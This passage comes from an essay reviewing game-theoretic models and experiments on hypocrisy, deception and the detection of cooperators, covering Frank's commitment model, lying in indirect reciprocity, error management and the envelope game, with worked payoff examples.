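| 2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1 | Hypocrisy |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 1 | Hypocrisy |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1 | Cooperation |

A defector with one neighbour who cooperates or pretends to will not give up 1 unit of payoff to cooperate, but he will switch to hypocrisy. He then puts pressure on his own neighbours, who also become hypocrites. Once hypocrites surround one another, they lose less by cooperating than by pretending. Korman and Vacus ran simulations that began with 99 per cent defectors. Hypocrisy spread first, and then almost everyone cooperated. When they removed the option of hypocrisy, the players kept defecting.

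This works only if people disapprove of hypocrites to the right degree. In the example, the penalty that each neighbour imposes on a hypocrite has to lie between 0.2 and 0.3. If it is lower, players stay hypocrites permanently, and if it is higher, defectors never become hypocrites. When Korman and Vacus simulated players who chose at random 5 per cent of the time, the populations were more mixed, and on some networks cooperation emerged even when the penalty was above the upper limit.

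The lower limit matters more for the selection hypothesis. Hypocrites turn into cooperators only if their neighbours detect the pretence often enough to put them at a disadvantage. If they could hide it perfectly, they would have no reason to stop.

### When people can't trust what they hear

In these two models, hypocrisy helps because other people believe the hypocrites or give in to their pressure. But reputation-based cooperation also depends on people telling the truth about one another, and the standard models include no reward for doing so.

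*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) adds lying to an earlier model in which agents learn one another's reputations partly through gossip. Liars could call everyone good, call everyone bad, or report the opposite of what they believed. Most simulations began with 80 per cent of agents reporting honestly and 80 per cent using a cooperative strategy. The benefit of help ranged from one to five times its cost.

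Számadó and colleagues tested four norms in 1,700 runs each, and cooperation collapsed in more than 97 per cent of the runs. They counted cooperation as surviving if it was still above 5 per cent after 10,000 generations. It survived in 96 runs under simple standing, 89 under shunning, 2 under the norm that approves of all help, and none under stern judging. Starting with 90 per cent honest agents made little difference.

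Talking neither helped nor harmed the speaker, so the number of honest speakers drifted at random, and lying could spread without giving liars an advantage. Once enough agents were lying, helpers could no longer tell who deserved help. Honest agents made matters worse by passing on lies they believed. Selfish agents then did better than cooperators and took over.

Lying witnesses are a serious problem for the conditions that Ohtsuki and colleagues derived, because those conditions assume that everyone agrees on everyone's reputation. In that model, a private refusal that comes out damages the reputation of the person who refused. If witnesses can lie, some refusals will go unpunished and some honest agents will get undeserved bad reputations, so private honesty brings less benefit.

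Számadó and colleagues conclude that something besides reputation has to keep people truthful, not that reputation can't support cooperation. Speakers might share an interest with their listeners, lying might harm the liar, or listeners might check one report against another. The agents in their model have none of these safeguards, because they meet at random in a large population and never deal with the same person again. Real people are better at judging reports. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, cite evidence that people give gossip more credit when it comes from several independent sources, and that they consider the speaker's relationship with the person being discussed.

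Agents can also lie about themselves. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) compares agents who try to help only fellow cooperators, agents who openly refuse everyone, and deceivers who refuse everyone but give up a little of their payoff to hide it. In one example, cooperators earn 1 per round from dealing with one another. A deceiver whose disguise works 80 per cent of the time earns 1.26 from them, minus what she gives up for the disguise, so she takes over if that loss is small. If the disguise works only half the time, she earns at most 0.90 and can't spread.

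Deceivers who pretend to cooperate do well only until they have replaced the cooperators. They then have nobody left to fool, and those who openly refuse to cooperate do better because they put no effort into pretending. Deceivers survive in the long run only if cooperators get better at spotting them as deceivers become more common. Cooperators and deceivers can then coexist, much as Mealey suggested for sociopaths and everyone else.

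McNally and Jackson also tested whether cooperation leads to deception, using data on 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3 according to whether its members form coalitions, share food and care for one another's young. More cooperative species had more reported deception, even after McNally and Jackson adjusted for brain measurements and the amount of research on each species. The relative size of the neocortex, which other researchers had linked to deception, had no clear effect. These results support the idea only tentatively, because the records of deception were mostly anecdotes and the sample was small.

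### What people do when they can misreport

Experiments suggest that many people will lie about their contributions if they can, but cooperation doesn't always collapse as a result. The largest experiment, reported in *Misrepresentation of group contributions undermines conditional cooperation* (van den Berg, Liu and colleagues, 2022), involved 870 people in China and the United States, who played a public goods game in fixed groups of five for ten rounds. Each point a player contributed returned between 0.3 and 0.5 points to every member of the group, including the contributor. Players never learned the exact figure, so they couldn't work out from their earnings who had lied. In some groups, players could overstate or understate their contributions to the others.

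Of those who could misreport, 77 per cent did so at least once and 19 per cent did so in every round. Most tended to exaggerate, but about one in nine tended to claim less than they had given, which a wish to look generous can't explain.

The lies made people respond less to one another. When players saw true contributions, they gave an average of 0.60 points more for each extra point the others had given in the previous round, compared with 0.27 points more when they saw only claims. This is a sensible reaction to claims that may be false, but it weakens the incentive to contribute, because generosity brings less in return.

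Average contributions fell much less consistently. van den Berg and colleagues compared groups that could misreport with groups that couldn't in each country, once when players saw what each person claimed and once when they saw only the group's total. Groups that could misreport contributed clearly less in only one of these four comparisons, among Chinese players who could see individual claims. The paper's title is accurate about conditional cooperation, but the results don't show that lying generally makes people give less.

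Unlike the players in Bodnar and Salathé's experiment, these players knew that others could lie, and they discounted what they saw. This makes it doubtful that false claims could sustain cooperation for long among people who have learned to expect them.

In another experiment, reported in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016) let participants spend money to appear more cooperative than they had been. Overall cooperation hardly changed. *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, which reports simulations based on this experiment, explains that cooperation continued at the expense of honest players, whom the dishonest ones deceived. The pattern also held in simulations with larger populations and longer periods. So pretenders may already be benefiting in a society where people still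 help one another, and measuring total cooperation would not reveal this.

Which strategies a model includes can also affect its conclusions. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2025), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, studied a game in which players exchange costless messages before deciding whether to cooperate. Earlier models of this kind often left out some possible strategies. When Song and colleagues included all eight, cooperation survived under a wider range of conditions, and strategic defection disrupted cooperation but was fragile.

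### Why the models say nothing about motive

Honesty survives in the model by Ohtsuki and colleagues because it benefits the honest agent. Each agent follows a fixed rule about when to help, and selection keeps the rules that bring the greatest benefit. Ohtsuki and colleagues take their results to suggest that "strategic reputation building" drives the evolution of these strategies, but the agents don't build their reputations strategically.

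In the example where one private act in five becomes known, two donors might both help in private for different reasons. One cares about the recipient, and the other has calculated that refusing would lose her 1.67 and save her only 1. They give up the same amount, receive the same help and leave the same number of copies, so selection can't favour either over the other. The same is true in the model by Korman and Vacus, where everyone may end up cooperating because cooperation has become the choice with the smallest loss. Any share of such a population, from none to all, could have moral integrity.

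The two donors would behave differently if private acts came to light only one time in ten. The calculating donor would notice that refusing now meant losing 0.91, which is less than the loss from helping, and would stop helping in private. The donor who cared would go on helping and lose 0.09 more each time than if she had refused. Selection would then work against her, but slowly, because the difference is small.

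As long as selection favours private honesty, a donor who cares about others does no worse than one who calculates. She could do better if calculation took effort, if she were less likely to misjudge who was watching, or if other people could tell that she cared. Ohtsuki and colleagues leave all three possibilities out of their model, in which agents choose freely between helping and refusing, and observers judge only their actions.

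## Can others tell the committed from the pretenders?

An agent who really cares about acting well could do better than a calculating one if other people could recognise her before dealing with her. The economist Robert Frank built his book *Passions within Reason* (1988) around this possibility. He argued that emotions are *commitment devices*, which keep people to a course of action they would drop on cool calculation. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, gives two of Frank's examples: guilt can stop a person from cheating when she would gain by it, and anger can make her punish a cheat even when doing so leaves her worse off.

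Feelings like these would put a person at a disadvantage if nobody knew she had them. But Frank thought they show in people's faces, posture and breathing, so others can pick her for ventures that depend on trust. He used "honest" for someone who refrains from cheating even when nobody could punish her for it. This requires more than behaving honestly, which a calculating person may do for fear of exposure.

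Suppose two strangers enter a venture in which each can cooperate or cheat. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 6 and his partner gets 0. They never meet again, and nobody else learns what they did.

If committed agents and pretenders look exactly alike, commitment dies out, because pretenders earn 2 more on average whatever the mix. When 80 per cent of people are committed, for example, a committed agent earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, while a pretender earns 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. If everyone can tell the types apart at a glance, committed agents deal only with one another and earn 4. Pretenders can then deal only with each other and earn 2, so they die out instead.

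In Frank's most interesting case, which lies between these two, a committed agent can find out what a partner is like, but screening lowers her payoff by 1. If she screens and deals only with committed partners, she gets 4 − 1 = 3. If she trusts blindly, she gets on average 4 times the share of people who are committed. She therefore does better by trusting blindly only when that share is above three-quarters.

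| Share who are committed | Blind trust would earn | Better choice for the committed | Committed agents earn | Pretenders earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | Screen | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.8 | Screen | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | Trust blindly | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | Trust blindly | 3.6 | 5.6 |

When committed agents make up more than three-quarters of the population, they stop checking whether others are committed, and pretenders spread. Once the committed share falls below three-quarters, they start checking again and pretenders decline. The population therefore settles near that threshold, with both types remaining.

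Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* concludes that pretenders are more common where it is harder to find out what someone is like. With these payoffs, the committed share would settle at 90 per cent if screening lowered an agent's payoff by 0.4, and at 60 per cent if it lowered the payoff by 1.6. If the loss were more than 2, a committed agent who screened would earn less than pretenders earn from one another, and commitment would die out. This bears on the fifth premise of the case for pessimism, because if intelligence improves faking faster than it improves detection, the loss from screening grows, and commitment could decline gradually and then collapse.

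### How well people predict cooperation

*The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, reports an experiment on whether people can recognise cooperators. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a game like the one above with each of the others. They could make promises, but nobody would enforce them. Each person then chose privately whether to cooperate and predicted what the other two would do.

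About 74 per cent of the choices were cooperative. Participants were right 81 per cent of the time when they predicted that someone would cooperate, and 57 per cent of the time when they predicted that someone would defect (cheat, in this game). Overall they were right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent if they had made the same mix of predictions at random. Predicting cooperation every time would have been right 74 per cent of the time, so judging individuals hardly improved overall accuracy. But it did help identify some of the defectors, since people whom others expected to defect were more than twice as likely to do so as the average participant. In sessions where participants had less information, accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

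Several teams have repeated the experiment. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three new versions and pooled them with the original and two other replications, which gave 1,368 predictions by about 700 people. They measured accuracy with an *odds ratio*, which compares the odds that observers predict cooperation from a cooperator with the odds that they predict it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means that observers do no better than chance. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. If half the people being judged were defectors and observers leaned neither way, observers would be right about 60 per cent of the time, a little better than the 54 per cent people achieve when trying to spot lies.

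The individual results varied widely. One of the new studies found an odds ratio of 0.90, no better than guessing, and another found 4.00. Sparks and colleagues note that the study with the 0.90 result had the largest groups, so its participants had less chance to get to know each person. That explanation is tentative, since it rests on one study with 60 participants.

In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) asked 105 students to chat in groups of three for ten minutes and told them about the game only afterwards. Other students watched the conversations on video, and only some of them knew beforehand that they would have to predict the choices.

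| Who made the predictions | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Frank's participants, after 30 minutes | 76% | 65% |
| Manson's participants, about their own partner | 53% | 52% |
| Manson's participants, about the other two | 54% | 57% |
| Video viewers who did not expect to predict | 56% | 51% |
| Video viewers who expected to predict | 52% | 50% |

Only the accuracy of the video viewers who did not know what was coming approached statistical significance, and their success came entirely from predictions about the opposite sex, which nobody had expected. The participants seem to have based their guesses on their own behaviour. In 87 per cent of cases, they guessed that a partner had made the same choice they had made with that partner, whether to cooperate or defect.

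The timing of the announcement may explain much of the conflict between these results. People who know that a game is coming can discuss it, and Manson and colleagues point out that the task then becomes detecting liars rather than defectors. A promise also gives observers something definite to judge. But only an announced game gives would-be defectors a reason to put on an act during the conversation, and the selection hypothesis is about situations where people have such a reason. People did better in the experiments where others had a reason to fool them, which is encouraging for Frank.

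But the conversation may also have changed what people intended to do. Two people who get on well may both decide to cooperate and correctly expect it of each other, without either recognising a lasting trait in the other. Experiments that collect predictions after an announced game can't show whether someone detected commitment or helped to create it.

Observers learn less from faces alone. In *You Can Judge a Book by Its Cover* (2007), Jan Verplaetse and colleagues found that observers could pick out defectors from photographs taken at the moment of decision, but not from photographs taken earlier. So observers may have been detecting the decision more than the person's character. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues concluded in a 2017 review, *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?*, that people can detect cooperators slightly accurately after meeting them or watching them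 on video, but have more difficulty with still pictures.

### Is better than chance good enough?

Committed agents can earn less than pretenders even when they judge commitment more accurately than chance. In Frank's example, an agent who cooperates loses 2 and her partner gains 4. Suppose almost everyone is committed but cooperates only with people they judge to be committed, and these judgments are right 60 per cent of the time. A committed agent then gives help in 60 of every 100 meetings and receives it in 60. Including a base payoff of 2, she earns an average of 3.2 per meeting. A pretender receives help in only 40 meetings but never gives any, and earns 3.6. Judgments would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for the committed agent to earn more, even if making them didn't reduce her payoff.

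The result changes if help is worth more. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, and the same judgments, the committed agent earns 2.4 per meeting and the pretender 2.0. She keeps her lead as long as committed agents make up more than half the population. Below that, she wastes too much help on pretenders. So the modest accuracy found in the laboratory could support commitment when help is worth several times what the helper gives up, but not when it is worth only twice as much.

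Experimental earnings are evidence against Frank's view. In *Altruists with Green Beards*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) report that participants predicted one another's choices better than chance, yet selfish players earned more than *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate if they expect their partner to. They also argue that this accuracy doesn't require any visible sign of character, because the existence of conditional cooperators is enough to make choices predictable.

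Earnings are a fair test by Frank's own standard. In his reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), Frank restates his rule that a theory may assume people have unselfish tastes only if those tastes plausibly don't hold them back in competition for resources. But laboratories usually assign partners, while outside the laboratory a committed person can refuse to deal with someone she distrusts, and Frank expected her to gain by doing so.

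### When false claims carry a penalty

People also tell others directly what they stand for. *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (2025), an article in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, models when such claims are worth believing. Its example is a vegan organisation that wants to fill a comfortable job with a sincere vegan. The job is worth 1 to any applicant. The employer gets 1 from hiring a sincere vegan, 0 from hiring a meat-eater, and something in between from leaving the post empty.

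If applicants can claim to be vegan without effort or penalty, they all will. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, in which all types send the same signal and the employer learns nothing from it. He has to go by how common real vegans are. If they make up 70 per cent of applicants and an empty post is worth 0.6 to him, he hires whoever applies and sometimes gets a fraud. If an empty post is worth 0.8, he hires nobody, and the real vegans lose out because of the pretenders. If he could then tell them apart, he would hire the real vegans, leave the post empty otherwise, and get 0.94 on average instead of 0.8.

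Suppose people condemn anyone they catch professing a standard and breaking it. A meat-eater who claims to be vegan risks this penalty, while a real vegan hardly does. If the expected penalty is greater than the value of the job, the meat-eater is better off admitting that he eats meat. The result is a *separating equilibrium*, in which different types send different signals and the employer can believe their claims. If the expected penalty is less than the value of the job, an employer who relies on such claims will accept some false ones.

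The expected penalty is the chance of exposure multiplied by the sanction, and to deter a pretender it must exceed his gain. If the job is worth $5,000 to him, the sanction must be over $50,000 when the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, and over $500,000 when it is 1 per cent.

Such a large sanction can build up gradually, as in the model by Ohtsuki and colleagues, where an exposed hypocrite loses help round by round. When one private refusal in ten became known, each exposure lowered her payoff by about 9.1 in total. Ten refusals saved her 10, so hypocrisy left her slightly better off.

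The *Utilitas* article accepts that no single level of punishment would deter everyone. Some people care little about their reputation, so the same disgrace hurts them less. Punishing others also harms those who do it, and beyond some point it harms them more than the remaining hypocrisy does. Most likely, some pretenders give up and others carry on, much as in Frank's model.

A pretender can also claim to be vegan and then stop eating meat, though he would much rather eat it, an option the simple model omits. His employer would get the behavior he promised, but could not infer from it that he cares about animals.

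Heavy sanctions can also silence sincere people. Under the model's assumptions, a real vegan runs almost no risk of punishment, but people with real commitments have lapses and sometimes face unfair accusations. If the sanction were 12 times the gain and a sincere applicant had a one-in-ten chance of being caught in a lapse, her expected penalty would be 1.2 times the gain, so she would do better to keep quiet about her principles.

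### Why people dislike hypocrites

Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, tested whether people object to hypocrites' false signal of good behavior or to their inconsistency. Participants who read short descriptions of characters thought better of someone who condemned a wrong, because they took the condemnation as a sign that he didn't commit it himself. Condemning the wrong was even more convincing than saying "I don't do that". When the character turned out to do what he had condemned, participants judged him more harshly than someone who had directly lied about his conduct.

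When people condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it, participants judged them no worse than people who committed it and had never condemned it. Yet the people who made this admission had contradicted their own words as much as any hypocrite. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help. Participants therefore seem to have objected to the false impression hypocrites give of their own conduct, which an admission corrects only if it concerns the same conduct.

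These results explain why an employer who denounces racism and then discriminates in hiring seems worse than one who discriminates and says nothing, even though good words usually count in a person's favour. Similarly, people who have no objection to smoking may still condemn a chain-smoker who lectures others about it. In both cases the speaker's words gained him a reputation he had not earned.

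Sincere people can profess a standard while admitting that they don't meet it perfectly. A pretender gains less from admitting this, because he gives up part of the reputation he wants. But he can still gain from condemning others, which is easy and impresses people more than praising himself. Jordan and colleagues show that people dislike pretenders they catch doing this. The studies measured opinions of fictional characters, so the results don't show that the dislike outweighs what a real hypocrite gains before anyone finds out.

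Not everyone who condemns hypocrisy wants to protect honest communication. Politicians often attack an opponent's hypocrisy to discredit him, even when they don't mind the conduct itself. Their accusations may still make others more careful about what they profess, so condemning hypocrites could still serve its function even if many accusers act in bad faith.

### Choosing the willing over the able

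People's choice of partners may reveal more about them than their words. In *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues start from a conflict between wanting a partner who is able, with a lot to give, and wanting one who is willing to share what he has. The Martu picked generous hunters over skilful ones for joint hunts. In economic games, a large share of participants, sometimes a majority, choose a partner who gives a larger fraction of a small sum over one who gives more money but a smaller fraction. Many do so even when they know they will probably end up with less.

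Dhaliwal and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this choice can reveal commitment. Two partners meet repeatedly and can help each other in every round. A willing partner gives less per round than an able one but is likely to stay longer. Someone who plans to cheat should always choose the able partner, because either partner would stop helping her after the first round. Someone who plans to cooperate has to consider all the rounds.

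For example, suppose helping takes 1 point per round from the helper, an able partner gives 6 points per round for two rounds, and a willing partner gives 4 per round for five. A cooperator earns 2 × (6 − 1) = 10 with the able partner and 5 × (4 − 1) = 15 with the willing one. A cheat gets 6 from the able partner and 4 from the willing one. Only a cooperator would choose the willing partner, so others can tell that anyone who chooses him is a cooperator. They can't tell whether someone who chooses the able partner is a cheat, because cooperators also choose him when the difference in ability is large enough. If the willing partner stayed for only three rounds, a cooperator would earn 9 with him, so she would prefer the able one.

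Nine experiments, seven of them preregistered, support the main predictions. People who chose willing partners gained a moral reputation, and others were more likely to choose them as partners. Even participants who picked able partners for themselves preferred people who had picked willing ones. The preference was also a fairly reliable sign, since people who valued willingness gave more in a dictator game and scored lower on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others.

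However, people exaggerate this preference. They often claim to value niceness in their friends but pass over nice people for others who are more popular or attractive. Across many cultures, people rank kindness as the most important trait in a spouse, though in practice they may care more about looks. If preferring kind partners makes a person look moral, she has a reason to claim that preference whether or not it is real. Observers should therefore give more weight to the partner someone chose than to the kind she says she wants.

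Even an actual choice becomes worth faking once observers reward it. In the example, a cheat gives up 2 by choosing the willing partner, so she gains overall if the resulting reputation is worth more than 2. Dhaliwal and colleagues reply that her behaviour would soon lose her both the partner and the reputation. That may be true where news of cheating travels, but the value of the sign then depends on how quickly others expose her.

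### Does every trusted sign become worth faking?

Biologists make the same objection to Frank with a thought experiment about green beards. Imagine a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. Carriers would help each other, and the gene would spread. But a mutation that kept the beard without the helping would do better still, since its carriers would receive help without giving any. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, calls this a "falsebeard" gene and applies the idea to Frank's model. Agents can cooperate or defect, with or without the cooperator's sign, which makes four possible types. Frank's model includes two of these, cooperators with the sign and defectors without it. If defectors could also have the sign, they would drive the cooperators out.

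Manson and colleagues point out that if the sign were harder for defectors to produce, selection would favour any mutation that let them produce it as easily as cooperators do. They also describe a less gloomy possibility, in which deceivers and sceptical observers keep adapting to one another, with cooperation staying common and exploitation rare.

Koliofotis defends Frank by focusing on the emotion behind the behaviour. If sympathy causes both the warm expression and the helpful act, a mutation can't remove the help without also changing the expression. He calls this a *red-beard* explanation. The expression would remain a reliable sign if a mutation removed sympathy, but not if a mutation produced the expression in some other way. Actors, for example, can look warm without feeling sympathy. Self-deceived pretenders are a harder case for Koliofotis, because they may feel real sympathy and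 show it, then find an excuse not to help.

Some people may be able to fake the signs, but the evidence is weak. Among Manson's participants, those who scored higher on callousness and manipulation were less likely to cooperate under some conditions, such as with partners who often interrupted them. Yet their partners were, if anything, more likely to expect them to cooperate. This last result appeared in only one of four statistical models, so it may be a fluke.

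The objection is strongest against signs that are no harder for a pretender to give than for anyone else. But *Cooperating to show that you care* states the condition under which a sign isn't worth faking: signalling must leave honest signallers better off and dishonest ones worse off. This can happen if honest signallers lose less by signalling or gain more from it. For example, a hungry chick gains more from being fed than a full one does, so begging can be worth the effort for the hungry chick but not for the full one.

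A long record of fair dealing may meet this condition. An agent who wants a lasting partnership benefits from such a record for years, while one who plans to cheat benefits only until she cheats. If she passes up a gain of 1 in each of 20 deals to build her record, she gives up 20 in total. Her partners can make the deception unprofitable by never trusting her with more than 20. But the record shows only how she behaves when she has little to gain from cheating, and a partner who comes to trust her may eventually offer her much more.

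## Is being moral cheaper than pretending?

A pretender who builds a record of fair dealing has to behave well for a long time and then judge correctly when it is safe to stop. In *Moral Reputation*, Dan Sperber and Nicolas Baumard (2012) argue that the function of moral behaviour may be to secure a good reputation, and that the best way to secure one may be to have genuine moral motives rather than to fake them. They add that people probably also evolved a separate concern for reputation, because a good reputation may be too important to leave to moral feelings alone.

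Pretending to be moral has its own disadvantages. A pretender sometimes gets caught because she wrongly thinks she is alone, and people may distrust her if they notice her weighing up whether to help. The weighing also takes time and effort. These disadvantages count against the case for pessimism, which treats morality as the more burdensome option because an honest agent gives help that a pretender refuses to give.

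### Mistakes about who is watching

Suppose a person loses 1 point by helping, and loses 20 points' worth of later help if she is seen refusing. Helping is then the better bet whenever the chance of being seen is above 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. If she is 90 per cent sure that she is alone, she should still help, because refusing would save her 1 point and lose her 2 on average. But if she is 99 per cent sure, she should refuse, because she would save 1 point and lose only 0.2 on average.

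This is an example of *error management*, the idea that when one kind of mistake is much worse than another, selection favours agents who make the less harmful mistake more often. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, compare it to a meerkat's response to an alarm call. Running from a false alarm wastes a little energy, but ignoring a real one can be fatal, so meerkats should run even when they aren't sure there is a predator. Similarly, people can rarely be certain that nobody will find out what they do, and a single witness can tell many others. Raihani and Bshary suggest that selection may therefore have led people to behave as though they are observed most of the time.

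The best-known model of this kind concerns a different mistake, misjudging whether you will meet a partner again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, studied agents who were unsure of this. In their main examples, half the pairs met only once and the rest met repeatedly. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 3. Cooperators played *tit-for-tat*, helping in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Defectors never helped. Before choosing whether to cooperate or defect, each agent used an imperfect clue to work out which kind of encounter was more likely.

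The first generation almost never cooperated in encounters they judged to be one-offs. In one set of simulations, these judgments were wrong 16 per cent of the time. Agents evolved to cooperate in 96 per cent of the encounters they believed were one-offs when repeated encounters lasted ten rounds on average, and in 87 per cent when they lasted five.

These agents cooperated because defecting by mistake lost them far more than cooperating by mistake. Ten rounds of mutual help earn an agent 10 × (3 − 1) = 20. Defecting against a tit-for-tat partner earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so an agent that defects in a repeated encounter gives up 17. Cooperating in a one-off encounter gives up only 1. With a cooperative partner, helping therefore earns more on average if the chance of meeting again is above 1 in 18, or about 5.6 per cent.

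Delton and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to agents who think nobody is watching, though they did not model that case. They conclude that generosity may be a basic part of human nature rather than a veneer over selfishness.

Their result depends on how much an agent loses by defecting in the first round of a repeated encounter. Raihani and Bshary report the objection that tit-for-tat is unforgiving and that the defectors in the model never repent. Suppose an agent defects in the first round, finds that the encounter is repeated, and cooperates from then on. She earns 3, loses 1 while her partner retaliates, and earns 2 in each of the remaining eight rounds. Her total is 18, only 2 less than if she had cooperated from the start. She therefore does better by defecting first unless the chance of meeting again is above one in three.

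In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, Zefferman added forgiving and repentant strategies to the simulations. This greatly reduced the advantage of cooperating in apparent one-offs, and in some cases selection favoured defecting. Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that people lose a little by helping a stranger they never meet again, and much more by refusing to help one they do meet again. But how much more they lose depends on whether the other person forgives them, which is what the two sides disagree about. A partner who can choose someone else may leave before seeing any repentance, so the original result is more plausible where people are free to pick their partners.

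Even where the result holds, it doesn't show that selection favours sincere generosity. The agents in these simulations first decide whether an encounter is a one-off, and the original generation then acts as if that judgment were certain. A selfish agent who calculated better would allow for the 16 per cent chance of being wrong and cooperate for her own benefit. So the possibility of error gives generous agents an advantage only over selfish agents who ignore it.

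Delton and colleagues also ran simulations in which agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe an encounter was a one-off could evolve. When repeated encounters lasted ten rounds, these agents cooperated in about 60 per cent of actual one-offs. They were generous because they were so reluctant to conclude that they would never meet the other person again, which is closer to excessive caution than to concern for others. The agents that cooperated despite believing they were in a one-off could have been moved by either concern or habit.

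Better information weakens the argument from error. When Delton and colleagues gave agents clearer clues, so that they were wrong about only 7 per cent of apparent one-offs, cooperation in those encounters fell from 96 to 47 per cent (repeated encounters lasted ten rounds in both cases).

The same thing happens with privacy. Suppose others observe an agent in 100 of 1,000 encounters, and she cannot tell which. She loses 1,000 if she always helps and 2,000 if she always refuses, so she should always help. Now suppose she learns to recognise 90 per cent of the observed encounters, and wrongly suspects an observer in 10 per cent of the private ones. She then suspects an observer in 180 encounters and feels alone in 820, of which 10 are observed. If she helps only when she suspects an observer, she loses 380, made up of 180 from helping and 200 from being caught. She still misjudges 100 encounters,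 but she now loses much less by pretending than by always helping.

People distinguish between these situations to some extent. Raihani and Bshary cite studies in which participants cooperated more when others could see them, and less when they would not meet again. This is consistent with error management, which predicts only that people will be more cautious than the evidence of privacy seems to justify. Some experiments found that even pictures of eyes made people more generous, which would suggest a great deal of caution, but other researchers failed to replicate the effect.

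If observers get better at discovering what agents do, helping benefits the helper more often. That would improve the conduct of selfish agents as well as sincere ones.

### Why people distrust those who calculate

Someone who weighs the costs before doing the right thing may also lose trust because other people notice her doing it. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of someone who asks colleagues to proofread a paper. A colleague who agrees at once will impress him, but he will be warier of one who first asks how many pages it has. Both may end up helping, but the second seems more likely to refuse when the paper is long.

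Their model, the *envelope game*, has two players, here called Ann and Ben. In each round, Ann receives an envelope containing the amount she could gain by cheating. She chooses whether to look inside, then cooperates or defects. Ben sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. If he does, another round follows with probability *w*.

Ann earns *a* each time she cooperates. If she defects, she earns *L* when the temptation is low and *H* when it is high, and both are more than *a*. The temptation is low in a share *r* of rounds, where *r* is more than half. Ben gains when Ann cooperates and loses when she defects. His loss is large enough that he would rather not deal with her if she cooperates only when the temptation is low.

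If Ann always cooperates and Ben stays, she earns *a*/(1 − *w*) in total on average. If Ben leaves whenever she looks, looking makes this their last round, so she may as well defect whatever the envelope contains. Never looking is therefore an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *rL* + (1 − *r*)*H*.

The right-hand side is the average temptation. If Ben instead lets Ann look and leaves only when she defects, she will cooperate every time only if the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation:

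*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *H*.

When the value of the relationship lies between the average and the largest temptation, Ann can be trusted only if she doesn't look at the temptation. Suppose she earns 1 per round by cooperating, and there is a 90 per cent chance of another round, so the relationship is worth 10. The temptation is 2 in 90 per cent of rounds and 30 in the rest, so it averages 4.8. Ben gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 15 when she defects. The table shows their average total earnings.

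| Ann's strategy | Ben leaves only if she defects | Ben leaves if she looks or defects |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks, always cooperates | Ann 10, Ben 10 | Ann 10, Ben 10 |
| Looks, always cooperates | Ann 10, Ben 10 | Ann 1, Ben 1 |
| Looks, defects only if the temptation is high | Ann 20.5, Ben −3.2 | Ann 3.9, Ben −0.6 |
| Always defects | Ann 4.8, Ben −15 | Ann 4.8, Ben −15 |

If Ben doesn't mind Ann looking, she does best by waiting for a large temptation and taking it. She cooperates nine times out of ten, so she may seem reliable for a while, but Ben loses on average. If he leaves as soon as she looks, she does best by never looking, and both earn 10.

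Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread through evolution or learning. Starting from random mixtures of strategies, the populations could settle on never looking or on always defecting. Where the relationship was worth more than the largest temptation, they could also settle on a mixture of cooperators who looked and cooperators who didn't. Defection is always an equilibrium, so distrust of calculation can't create cooperation in every population. When even the largest temptation is too small to make Ann cheat, Ben has no reason to care whether she looks.

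The model assumes that Ann cannot look while appearing not to. Hoffman and colleagues think this is realistic because people who deliberate take longer to answer, ask revealing questions and sometimes blush or stammer. They consider this assumption weaker than Frank's. As they read him, Frank assumes that someone who visibly has a feeling such as love today cannot defect tomorrow.

But a pretender doesn't need to hide her calculations perfectly. With the payoffs above, Ann earns more than 10 by looking, and defecting only when the temptation is high, if Ben notices less than about a quarter of the times she looks. A person who reasons quickly might decide without a visible pause, and one who expects a request might work out her answer beforehand. So faster reasoning weakens this argument unless observers also get better at telling how someone reached a decision. The argument becomes stronger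 if they can inspect that person's reasoning directly.

Better information is a problem for sincere agents too. Someone who already knows what she would have to give up for every favour can't show that she is trustworthy by not asking. Others would need different evidence that she isn't swayed by how much she would give up.

### Does avoiding calculation earn trust?

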